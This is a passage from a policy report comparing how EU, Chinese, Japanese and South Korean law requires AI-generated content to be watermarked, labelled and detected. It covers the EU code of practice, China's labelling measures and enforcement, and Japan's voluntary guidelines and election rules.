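Signatories have to provide a free detector for every mark. They can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if the service is expensive to run, but they may never charge regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. Social networks are not exempt, so a platform that wanted to check every upload with a small provider's detector might have to pay for it.

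The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the content. The result has to show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can download a signed copy of the result with a time-stamp and a hash of the content, which a writer accused of using AI could show to an editor or a court. The provider has to delete the submitted content immediately afterwards.

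The code makes an exception for watermarks in plain text. Because their detectors are less reliable and could mislead people, a signatory may restrict access to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods exist. Anthropic offers its detector to groups that closely match the code's list of experts, so the code appears to permit its restrictions. The list is not exhaustive, so a signatory could also admit social networks, but it does not have to. The platforms where people read AI-written posts may therefore have no way to check them for a watermark that the law required.

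Forensic detection, which needs no mark, is optional under the code. When the experts finished the code, they did not consider such detection "mature enough to comply with the quality requirements" of Article 50(2). That judgement is less convincing for text than for video, because the best commercial text detector may do better on short passages than the watermark the code requires. However, the code is concerned only with providers identifying their own output, and a company that has to prove its own model wrote a text needs something different from a tool that recognises AI writing in general.

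Signatories have to measure their error rates and test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, filming a screen, paraphrasing and translation. The code sets no maximum error rate, and companies may use their own benchmarks until common ones exist. Paraphrasing removed or badly weakened the text watermarks in every test described earlier, so no chatbot provider can fully meet the robustness requirement today. Providers don't have to, because the requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible". In effect, a provider has to know how easily its text watermark breaks and show the authorities its documentation when they ask.

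### One check instead of many

The code is also meant to spare viewers from trying one company's detector after another. Signatories have to use an established standard for metadata from the start, so any software that supports the standard can read it. No such standard exists for watermarks, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together in at least one of several ways.

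Signatories can adopt a common access method, so that one service can send a file to all the relevant detectors and interpret the results. They can build a shared detector that any other signatory may join. Or they can add a signpost to the content, an openly readable mark that directs software to the right company's detector. They may also use another solution if it works comparably well.

A signpost would help platforms most. A platform could read the signpost on each upload and query one detector instead of dozens, or none if there is no signpost. But a signpost that everybody can read is also easier to find and remove, and an attacker who copied one onto a genuine video could at least cause confusion. The code requires safeguards against misuse and forbids solutions that weaken the other watermarks. A common access method would give attackers less to target but create far more traffic.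 The companies may also choose different solutions, and if four companies adopted four of them, viewers would be little better off than before.

### Labels that deployers add

The second half of the code is for deployers. They can use a free EU icon with the letters "AI" or their own equivalent. Some versions of the EU icon add the word "generated" or "modified", because people in user tests understood those better. On a video, the icon has to appear at the start and, where possible, again at regular intervals, so that people who join late or see only a clip still get the notice. Audio-only deepfakes begin with a short spoken disclaimer.

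The label has to be noticeable without a click. The guidelines allow a deployer to rely on a platform's own labelling tool if the result is clear enough, but a notice under layers of menus does not qualify. Many Instagram labels are not directly visible, so an advertiser who ticks Instagram's disclosure box for a deepfake could still be breaking the law. Putting the icon in the video itself would be safer.

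The code mostly encourages platforms to act, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. A signatory that also runs a social network "is encouraged" to preserve metadata there and to offer users the EU icon when they upload. Meta's signature therefore commits it to marking what Meta AI generates, but not to keeping other companies' C2PA data on Instagram.

### Who signed and what it changes

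By 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites.

xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Adobe, ElevenLabs and TikTok are not on the providers' list. Some of them already mark their output, and all of them have the same legal duty as the signatories if they offer generators in the EU. Of the two model developers behind most of the small image apps in Rijsbosch and colleagues' study, Black Forest Labs has signed and Stability AI has not.

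The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so the authorities will mostly check whether signatories are keeping to it. A company that didn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the law, and the Commission expects it to compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences. Such a company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its systems. If a signatory breaks the law, the authorities may take its commitments into account and lower the fine.

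Signing the code is therefore mostly a matter of convenience, and it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign still have a reason to follow the code closely, because any other method has to hold up against it. The European Commission wrote in its questions and answers that the code imposes nothing beyond the AI Act. That is formally true, but the Act requires marks that work "as far as this is technically feasible", and the code is the most concrete account of what this means for a company deciding between one layer of marking and two.

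### What the Digital Services Act adds

Any EU duty on platforms to show a label has to come from a different law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, regulates online services, and its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube are all above that size.

These companies have to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to make sure that deepfakes carry "prominent markings" when the platform displays them and to give users an easy way to declare such content. This measure covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software, and it applies no matter who posted them, so the exemption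 for private uploaders has no effect here.

Marking AI content is one of the measures a platform may choose, so a platform could argue that fact-checking or reduced reach deals with the risk well enough. One unlabelled video would also be unlikely to prove a breach, because the legal test is how the company manages the risk across its service. But the AI Act may gradually make it harder to argue that other measures are enough. The Commission expects large platforms to use providers' marks to find AI content. Once most big generators add readable marks and the detectors work together, a platform that ignores the marks will struggle to explain why reading them would be unreasonable.

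Smaller platforms have no such duty. Platforms of all sizes have the DSA's safe harbour for hosting services, which means they aren't liable for users' illegal content if they don't know about it and act quickly once they do. The safe harbour gives them little reason to label AI content, since a deepfake isn't illegal merely because it is a deepfake, and the AI Act doesn't make a private person's deepfake illegal for lack of a label. If the politician in one of the test clips reported it as defamatory, the platform would have to assess it under the relevant national law. According to the guidelines, an AI label should make no difference to this assessment, so the platform couldn't answer the complaint by adding one.

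The DSA also forbids authorities to impose a general duty on platforms to monitor what their users store or to actively look for illegal activity. A law requiring every platform to run a forensic detector on every upload would come close to such a duty. Checking for a standard mark is less intrusive, since the software looks for one signal and doesn't need to interpret the content, but it still has to examine every file. It is uncertain whether the courts would accept a law requiring such checks. The ban applies only to authorities, so platforms remain free to scan uploads voluntarily, as YouTube does.

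The Commission has begun to use the DSA against harmful AI content. In March 2024 it asked eight large platforms and search engines how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including the viral spread of deepfakes. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. X's sister company made the generator and X spread the results, so the case is a poor guide to how the Commission would treat a platform that merely overlooked another company's mark.

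### The three clips under EU law

Clip A's provider has complied with the AI Act. The video reaches the platform with signed metadata and a watermark, and a free detector can check for both. The woman who made it is exempt because she acted privately, and the platform is not a deployer. So nobody has a duty under the Act to tell viewers that the video is fake, although two companies could establish this within seconds. If an advertising agency had posted the same file, it would have had to label the video from the first frame.

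The DSA may lead a very large platform to add a label as part of its general duty to reduce risks. A platform with ten million users in the EU would add one only under its own policy. The law guarantees a viewer of clip A only a detector, which she can use if she becomes suspicious.

Clip B tests the robustness requirement. If the poster lost only the metadata by accident, clip B is the same as clip A for any platform that reads watermarks. If she deliberately removed both marks, the provider has probably not broken the law, because its marks only have to withstand attacks as far as is technically feasible. The provider might still recognise the video from a stored fingerprint or with its own forensic detector, but the code makes both optional. The poster may have broken the provider's terms of use, but that matters little if the provider can't identify her.

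Clip C falls almost entirely outside Article 50. A developer that publishes only a model's weights is not covered, though one that releases a complete open-source image or video generator is. The person at her home computer and the platform are both exempt. The AI Act therefore required nothing of anyone between the model's release and the video's last viewing. The DSA's duty to reduce risks still applies to the largest platforms, but they would have to find the clip with forensic methods that the code's experts considered immature.

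Clips A and C therefore look the same to a viewer who doesn't check, which is an odd result for a law meant to help people recognise AI content. For clip A, the EU requires the harder part of the solution, the marks and detectors, but doesn't require platforms to read the marks and attach a label. Platforms could do this with little effort and without deciding whether the poster is a private person.

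### Objections and early evidence

PetaPixel quotes Meta as warning against a "growing array of different labels and disclosures" that would overwhelm people and add complexity for providers. The common icon and the exemptions for minor edits partly address this stated concern. But the icon is optional, and neither the AI Act nor the code requires platforms to use it, so a person may still see an EU icon in an advert, "AI info" on a friend's post and a third wording on YouTube. A uniform label across platforms would address the concern better, though it would also mean more regulation.

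Some users objected to watermarks because they feared the marks would make AI writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts rejected this claim. The tests of SynthID-Text on prose support the experts. One model did slightly worse on programming problems with the watermark, but that matters less now that source code is exempt.

Experts in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) raised a more serious concern, that technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. The code's February 2027 deadline is a response to the lack of standards. Until then, an authority can fine a company for having no detector, but it will find it much harder to prove that a detector is not interoperable enough. It will also be hard to prove that a detector is not reliable enough, because there is no maximum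 error rate.

Labels might also backfire. UniSC's *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory*, an article from an Australian university, asks whether compulsory labels could make people more vulnerable to deepfakes. This could happen if people get used to labels on AI content and start to trust whatever has none. The private-uploader exemption makes this worse, because honest companies will label their deepfakes while an anonymous propagandist may have no duty to, so the unlabelled fakes will be the most likely to deceive. Labels that platforms add would reduce the problem for marked content, but clip C would still appear without one.

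For publishers, the main risk in Article 50(4) was that every article written with some help from AI would need a notice, which readers might take as a sign of poor quality. The editorial exemption removes that risk for newsrooms that check their work, and the code lets media companies rely on their existing procedures. As a result, readers won't learn that an AI wrote an article if an editor approved it. That seems a reasonable compromise, because news readers mostly need to know whether someone has checked the facts and will answer for mistakes.

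The marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December, so it is too early to audit companies' compliance. Tests from August and September, when the duty covered only new systems, suggest that providers are better at marking files than at giving the public a way to detect the marks. Most of the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues generated carried readable signals, but more than half of the large providers that Indicator and WITNESS examined had no dedicated public detector. Those providers now risk a fine unless they rely on a shared detector or a public standard, because the Commission interprets Article 50(2) as requiring that people have a means to detect the mark.

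## China: duties for generators, platforms, app stores and users at once

Chinese law imposes duties on private users and platforms, both of which the EU exempts. A private person who posts a deepfake must declare it, and a platform that recognises the video as AI-made must label it. These duties come from the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with three other government bodies in March 2025. They took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's marking duty.

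Some of these duties were already law. According to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), since March 2022 services that recommend content by algorithm have had to label synthetic content they discover, and since January 2023 generators have had to use both visible and hidden labels. But the earlier rules left companies to work out what a label should look like and where in a file to put the hidden one.

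### What the provider adds

A provider must put a visible label, which Chinese law calls an explicit label, on output that could confuse the public. OCPL notes that the rules don't clearly define confusion. But the mandatory technical standard GB 45438-2025 (国家市场监督管理总局, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法*, 2025) lists chatbots, cloned voices, face swaps and generators of pictures, music and video as typical cases, so few consumer products fall outside the duty.

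A picture's label must mention AI and include a word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must sit at an edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a frame of 1,920 by 1,080. A video must show the same label for at least two seconds at the start. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short, long, short, short). For text, a small raised "AI" is enough.

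A label printed in the picture survives a screenshot, unlike metadata, but anyone can see where it is and crop it out. Labels in the middle and at the end of a video are optional, so trimming the first two seconds may remove the only one.

The provider also has to write a hidden label into the metadata of every generated file, whether or not the content could confuse anyone. The standard defines a field for this called "AIGC", which contains a code for how certain the AI origin is, the provider's name or code, and a unique number for the file. A platform that later distributes the file adds its own name and number.

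Two more fields are reserved for security data, and a provider can choose to put a digital signature in one of them. Without a signature, the AIGC field is as easy to forge as the IPTC field that Meta reads.

The regulator chose this design mainly for its low cost. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC bureau that turns policy into technical rules. Yu accepts that watermarks are more robust but writes that many small and medium-sized sites lack the skill to handle them. The Measures therefore only encourage watermarks. To save storage and processing, the metadata records only the last platform that distributed the file, so a video that passes through three networks loses the record of the first two.

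China therefore requires less hidden marking than the EU's code of practice, which asks for both a watermark and signed metadata. It partly makes up for this by requiring a visible label, which helps viewers even when a platform doesn't read the hidden marking.

### Unlabelled copies, app stores and uploaders

Article 9 of the Measures (in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025) lets users ask for a copy without the visible label. An artist, for example, may be willing to disclose the use of AI but not want large letters across the picture. The provider may agree once its user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling. It must keep logs for at least six months, including who received the copy. The hidden metadata must stay in the file.

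Some companies have made this exception a selling point. OCPL found that Dreamina, an image and video generator from TikTok's parent ByteDance, puts visible labels on free users' output but lets paying users omit them. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance offers abroad, leaves the label off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. The people most likely to want an unlabeled copy can therefore get one fairly easily, leaving viewers to depend on the metadata and the user's honesty.

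App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling documents. This is a sensible way to reach small app makers that rent a model, because they depend more on the store than on the regulator's goodwill. But checking documents can't show whether the app labels its output properly, and it doesn't cover generators that people use outside an app store.

Anyone who posts AI-generated content has to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Article 10 also forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or from providing tools to do so. A developer in China who released a watermark remover like the ones made for Claude could break this rule. In the EU, only companies that signed the code have promised not to offer such tools.

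In May 2026 the CAC made declaration harder to avoid for short videos by requiring uploaders to choose one of six tags before posting. Five cover fictional scenes, AI-generated content, marketing, reposts and personal opinion, and the sixth is "no label needed". A few weeks later the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, tested twelve platforms. Ten required a choice, while JD.com and Baidu's publishing service let the reporter post without one (*六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026).

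Under this rule, a person who hides the use of AI has to make a false statement instead of leaving a box empty. That probably makes penalties easier to justify, but it doesn't help the platform identify the video as AI-generated. The tags may also overlap. If an uploader can choose only one, someone who copies an AI video from another site could truthfully tag it as a repost without disclosing the use of AI.

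### The platform's procedure

Article 6 requires platforms to check the metadata of each uploaded file. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must put a prominent notice beside the post saying so.

If the platform finds no such metadata but the uploader declares AI use, the notice has to state that the content may be AI-generated. If there is no metadata or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it tells viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases it also writes the result into the file's metadata, using the codes in the technical standard.

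| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | May be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces | Suspected AI-generated | 3 |

The graded wording is better than a single "AI" badge because viewers can tell a provider's record from a platform's guess. But the grades don't quite match the strength of the evidence. Content gets the cautious "may be" label when its uploader admits using AI, and the definite notice when it carries an unsigned metadata field, which someone could have forged.

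The "suspected" notice depends on what the platform detects. Yu writes that the system does not make detection compulsory, because many platforms have limited abilities, and instead combines users' declarations with the traces that platforms identify. A platform therefore has to label what it notices but, on this account, doesn't have to run an AI detector. It can still find many fakes easily, since software can read the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a frame.

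A platform that runs no detector may be able to lawfully show an unmarked fake without a notice, while one that installed a detector would have to label whatever it flagged and handle the complaints. This would discourage platforms from installing detectors. OCPL and the law firm Covington, in Inside Privacy (2025), read the rule more strictly, as requiring platforms to detect AI content. The wording of Article 6 fits Yu's account better, since it makes detection a condition for the label but doesn't require platforms to look for AI content.

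In practice the authorities press large platforms to look for AI content anyway. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Beijing's authorities directed platforms to upgrade their review systems, and that Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and others expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices. *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (申, 2026), a commentary on a state news site, describes the short-video rules as requiring detection models and strict review of suspected AI content. But there is no binding standard for detection accuracy. OCPL found only non-binding guidance, which it calls vague. A platform can't tell how many missed fakes the regulator will tolerate, so it has a reason to flag too much.

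### Official figures on enforcement

Yu reports that in the first four months major generators, including Doubao and DeepSeek, labelled more than 150 billion items, and major platforms added notices to more than 220 million. The platforms' total is about 1.8 million a day. Platforms therefore had working systems, but the share of AI items that had a notice is unknown because nobody knows how many people posted.

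In a survey one month after the rules began, 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels worked as a warning. The secretariat of the committee that wrote guidance on the labels ran the survey, which did not test whether people had become better at recognising unlabelled fakes.

The CAC has also acted against providers. In April 2026 it summoned the operators of three ByteDance products for failing to label AI content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The products were the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character app Maoxiang and Dreamina. The measures were inquiries, warnings, orders to correct the problem and penalties for the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

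*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a small Sichuan company's program inside the messaging app WeChat, which offered AI chat and pictures without visible labels, metadata or labels on exported files. In September the authorities announced that they had ordered it offline. The company had also skipped a compulsory security assessment, so the case doesn't show that missing labels alone would lead to such an order.

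The largest official enforcement totals come from a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026. In its second phase, the authorities removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. But the campaign also covered violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and the totals don't separate labelling failures from the rest. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives equally mixed figures for the first phase, including 6 million items and 26,000 accounts. The agency also lists an earlier action against false content without AI labels, which led to measures against 13,421 accounts.

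崔 (2026), in *短视频内容标注不规范？*, reports that in about two months platforms removed 241,000 short videos, penalised 21,000 accounts and corrected or added tags 1.275 million times. These totals cover all six tags for short videos, and the example cases were mostly staged stories, such as actors posing as delivery riders with small children. Platforms corrected or added tags about five times as often as they removed videos, which seems a reasonable priority for a rule about disclosure.

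### What independent observers found

OCPL's evidence from outside the government is less favourable. In February 2026 a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu, the social network known abroad as Rednote. In early June, after another campaign had begun, OCPL still found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat. Neither observation was a systematic count. An upload test in China like the one by Rijsbosch and colleagues would be better evidence than any of the official totals.

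OCPL also found many ways around the rules. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible labels, and free tools on GitHub do the same. Some AI companies also offer watermark-removal features that can delete the labels they added themselves.

Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. Xiaohongshu and Weibo users complained that detectors had flagged posts they wrote themselves, often ones that followed a popular template. Digital artists received "may contain AI" notices so often that some began to livestream their drawing to prove the work was theirs. OCPL argues that wrong flags also increase demand for evasion tools, because honest users start looking for ways to avoid the label. That seems plausible, and if so, a stricter detector could make the remaining fakes harder to find.

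Platforms differ in how much they do, partly because of their business models. Xiaohongshu reported handling more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, over 800,000 of them accounts run by AI. Its business depends on people trusting other people's recommendations, so it has its own reasons to remove AI-run accounts. A platform that earns money from any kind of traffic has less reason to go beyond what the regulator checks.

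### The Beijing case on a wrongly flagged post

A court has already ruled on a false flag of this kind. *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a summary of eight AI cases by the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院), describes a user named Tang who posted a little over 200 Chinese characters of advice about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform decided that the post contained undeclared AI content, hid the post and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract, saying that no AI had been involved.

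The court accepted that the platform could check posts for AI-generated content, because its community rules were part of its contract with users. It also held that a user should normally offer some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts or source files. But Tang had written the post on the spot, so no such evidence existed. The platform controlled both the detector and the decision, so the court expected it to justify the result.

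The platform submitted the official registration of its algorithm, but the court couldn't establish that this was relevant to the dispute. The court also rejected the platform's human review, which had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, because this test had no scientific basis. It ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed, then withdrew the appeal, so the judgment stands.

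The dispute must have begun before the Labelling Measures took effect, because the court published its summary only nine days afterwards, on 10 September 2025. The judgment therefore rests on the platform's contract and doesn't interpret Article 6. Courts use such "typical cases" as guidance, not as binding precedent, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. The Supreme People's Court has endorsed two of the eight cases, but not this one.

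The court's reasoning still matters for the "suspected" notice, since a platform that relies on a detector may have to explain the result to a judge. The court asked for a moderate explanation but didn't define one. A detector's score would probably not be enough on its own, but a published false positive rate for short posts, together with a reviewer's specific reasons, might be. The case only slightly reduces the incentive to flag too much, because the penalty for a wrong flag is small. The platform had to restore one post, while a platform that misses too many fakes risks a summons from the regulator.

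In another case, a Hangzhou court ordered two companies behind an AI service for writing fake recommendation posts to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026). The court found that the companies had not taken reasonable care in how the tool operated or what it was for. An AI label would not have solved the problem, because the posts falsely claimed that someone had tried the product.

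### The three clips under Chinese law

In all three cases the woman who posts the fake breaks Article 10, because she doesn't declare it. She would also have to choose a tag, and "no label needed" would be false.

Clip A should get a definite notice. The provider wrote the AIGC field and the file arrived unchanged, so the platform has to read the field and tell viewers that the video is AI-generated, even if she obtained a copy without the visible label. A video from a foreign generator that writes C2PA data may not get this notice, because the Chinese standard defines only its own field. A platform that checks only for that field would treat the video as unmarked.

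Clip B has lost its metadata. If the visible label is still in the opening frames, the platform can detect it and show the "suspected" notice, which is more than the EU's AI Act would require. If she cut out the label too, the platform can flag the video only if it runs a detector. She has also broken the ban on tampering, but it can't be enforced against her until someone finds the video. If she asked the provider for an unlabelled copy, it may have a log of her request, but without the file number it would need another way to match the video to the log.

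Clip C never had a mark, and no provider or app store was involved. The platform has to label the clip only if it detects traces of generation. Chinese law requires the uploader to disclose that the clip is AI-generated, while EU law requires nobody to do so. The Chinese authorities can therefore punish her once they know, but viewers who watched the clip before then may have seen no notice.

### Labels and the control of speech

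The official justification is that people need a simple way to recognise synthetic content. Yu mentions fraud, deepfakes and disinformation, along with practical uses such as spotting forged evidence in court and fake photographs in refund claims. The state news site's commentary also cites the public's right to know and describes the rules as aimed at malicious fakery, not ordinary AI-assisted work. European and American lawmakers give much the same reasons.

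Yu also presents labelling as a way to protect "social stability and national security" and to keep the internet "clean and upright", terms that in China can cover speech that is lawful elsewhere. The CAC wants labels to establish who generated a piece of content as well as whether AI did, which is more than viewers need to know that a video is AI-made. Every file has a number that the provider could use to trace it to an account, and Article 12 requires companies to share label information to help fight illegal activity.

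Police already punish people for false AI content. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* (2025) reports that a man received eight days' detention in March 2025 for using an AI writing tool to spread a rumour about a celebrity's gambling losses. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases that police published in August 2026. Two involved AI-made videos of car crashes. In a third, police accused a man of falsely claiming that a company's genuine video was AI-generated and of inventing an accident with a self-driving vehicle. Most people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties.

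Some of these posts could have done real damage, and many countries let companies sue over such claims. But labels are supposed to encourage people to question footage, and if the police can punish someone for wrongly calling a video fake, people may hesitate to question footage from a company or an official.

The metadata is a fairly weak tool for surveillance, since it doesn't contain the user's name and a screenshot removes it. The visible notices pose little danger to speech by themselves, and another country could adopt them without the file numbers or the duty to share information. The greater risk is to people who follow the rules, because the Measures contain no exception for satire or for private individuals. A person who uses AI to mock a local official has to declare the picture, and its file number may help the police find her.

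## Japan: guidance in place of a labelling duty, with South Korea's statute as a contrast

As of December 2026, no Japanese law requires providers to mark AI output, users to declare it or platforms to label it. Japan's AI law is mostly about what the government should do, and the documents that mention watermarks are voluntary guidelines. Parliament has passed one labelling duty, which covers only elections, starts in March 2027 and has no penalty.

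### Which texts bind companies

The AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, sets out what companies should do, according to *日本のAI法制* by the law firm network One Asia Lawyers (2026). Companies should try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government measures, but there is no penalty for failing to do either.

Under Article 16, the government investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then gives companies guidance or advice. One Asia Lawyers mentions press reports that the government may also name the company in some cases. A provider that ignored advice about marking its output would therefore risk bad publicity but not a fine.

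Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that reflect international norms. The resulting guideline, from December 2025, asks companies to try to develop technology that can identify AI output, such as watermarks, provenance records or APIs, and to build it in where necessary. One Asia Lawyers warns Japanese companies not to ignore the guideline just because it isn't binding, since any that offer generators in Europe face a binding version of it there.

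The cabinet also adopts a basic plan that sets government policy on AI. In the second plan, from July 2026, the government promises to keep reviewing the rules, including the Act itself.

| Text | Does it bind companies? | What it asks for on AI output |
|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act (2025) | Yes, without penalties | No marks or labels |
| Guideline under Article 13 (2025) | No | Try to develop watermarks, provenance records or APIs |
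| AI Guidelines for Business (2026) | No | Tell people that AI is in use; watermarks are an option |
| Hiroshima Process code (2023) | No | Mark output and offer a detection tool, where feasible |
| Election rules (from March 2027) | Yes, without penalties | Label AI images and videos posted during elections |

### What the business guidelines ask for

The most detailed Japanese guidance is the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The guidelines, now in version 1.2, divide companies into developers, who build AI systems; providers, who put them into products; and business users.

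All three should recognise that generative AI makes convincing disinformation easier to produce and "take necessary countermeasures", which the ministries don't specify. They should also tell the people concerned that they are using AI, and for what purpose. The list for providers includes a similar item, which a company could satisfy by stating on its website that its app uses AI, without marking any pictures. In a footnote, the ministries suggest watermarks as a way to help people judge very polished output.

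The guidelines give business users little advice on published content. If they use AI results to evaluate someone, they should tell that person, but nothing in their part of the guidelines covers an advertising agency that makes a deepfake. The agency would have to infer from the general advice on transparency and disinformation that it should label the video.

The guidelines have no category for platforms. A social network that offers its own image generator counts as a provider of that generator, but it is not asked to read the marks on other companies' files. The guidelines also exclude people who use AI privately, such as the woman who posts the three test clips.

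### The Hiroshima Process code

The guidelines are more specific about marks where they reproduce the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started when it chaired the G7.

Action VII of the code asks developers to develop and use "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", such as watermarks, where technically feasible. The provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content but "need not include user information". This limit is useful because viewers can learn that a video is AI-made without anyone being able to trace it to an account, which the file numbers in China's metadata may allow. Developers should also try to offer tools or APIs that let people check whether content came from their systems. Action X encourages them to help write international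 standards for watermarking and for telling AI content from other content.

The Hiroshima code is much less specific than the EU's code of practice, so two companies could both say they follow it while one watermarks every video and the other is still researching how to. The EU also encourages platforms to preserve marks, which the Hiroshima code does not do.

Since February 2025, developers have been able to publish reports on how they apply the code on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The first round, in April 2025, had 19 reports, seven of them from Japanese companies. By March 2026 there were 25, nine of them Japanese. Participants told the ministry that reporting had improved coordination between their teams, but this doesn't show how many of their files have a readable mark.

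### Platforms and elections

Japan's main law on platforms, the Information Distribution Platform Act, has been in force since April 2025. Its strictest duties apply to very large services that the government designates, and the first companies designated were Google, LY Corporation (which runs the messaging app LINE), Meta, TikTok and X. They must offer a clear way to request the removal of posts that violate someone's rights, such as defamatory posts. They must also have qualified people examine the requests, normally reply within seven days, and publish their removal criteria. A company that disobeys a government order to comply can be fined up to 100 million yen.

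These duties apply to posts that harm someone, whether or not AI made them. A politician can use the procedure against a deepfake, but the platform only has to consider the request and answer it. Seven days is also a long time to wait for an answer during a campaign for Japan's lower house, which can last just 12 days.

Campaign fakes led parliament to act. J-CAST's *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか* (2026) describes an AI-made video of a speech by the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, from the campaign in early 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) also reports allegations of AI smears in her party's 2025 leadership contest. Parliament approved new rules on 13 July. From March 2027, anyone who posts AI images or video on social media during an election must label them as AI-generated, as Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in *日本選舉新規定* (2026). The rules also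 forbid users and platforms to spread false or distorted information about candidates.

The amendments also cover the platform law. *選挙ＳＮＳ規制へ* (2026), in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper Akahata, reports that they oblige platforms to take the measures needed to reduce the harm that false information does to elections. The government plans to explain the required measures in guidelines, and there will be annual disclosures on how the rules are working.

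The authorities can't penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Hürriyet Daily News cites the business daily Nikkei's suggestion that Tokyo may have wanted to avoid the kind of dispute with Washington that EU fines on American platforms have caused. Officials said they had to balance free speech against fair elections. J-CAST's article *選管、警察や事業者などが連携する枠組みが必要* (2026) says there are no penalties and everything is left to the operators. The political scientist Kazunori Kawamura told J-CAST he wants a framework in which election commissions, the police and platforms work together.

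A rule without penalties won't get a person who wants to deceive voters to add a label. The annual disclosures may matter more. If the guidelines require platforms to publish how many AI videos they found and how many they labelled, outsiders could at least compare the figures, which nobody can do with China's enforcement totals.

### Originator Profile

Japanese newspapers (including the Yomiuri Shimbun), broadcasters and advertising companies are working with researchers on Originator Profile, a technology that identifies who published a web page so that readers can recognise a trustworthy source. It doesn't mark AI output. Jun Murai, a Keio University professor and internet pioneer, chairs the group.

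An independent body first checks who a publisher is and signs a profile containing the publisher's name and other details. For each article, the publisher then signs a record containing a hash of the content and the web address where it belongs. Software in the reader's browser checks both signatures and displays the publisher's profile. If a fake news site copies the article or someone changes a sentence, the check fails. Advertisers could also use the system to keep their adverts off fake sites.

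The signature proves who published an article, but the article may still be wrong, and an AI may have written it. Readers also need the software to check the signature, and a screenshot posted on a social network doesn't carry the record. So far the main users are the organisations behind the project. It would help only indirectly with the three test clips. A suspicious viewer could look for the video on a verified news site, but most honest people who film something on their phones won't have a profile either.

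### South Korea's labelling duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, requires companies, including foreign ones, that offer generative AI services to label the output. People and businesses that only use such a service are exempt.

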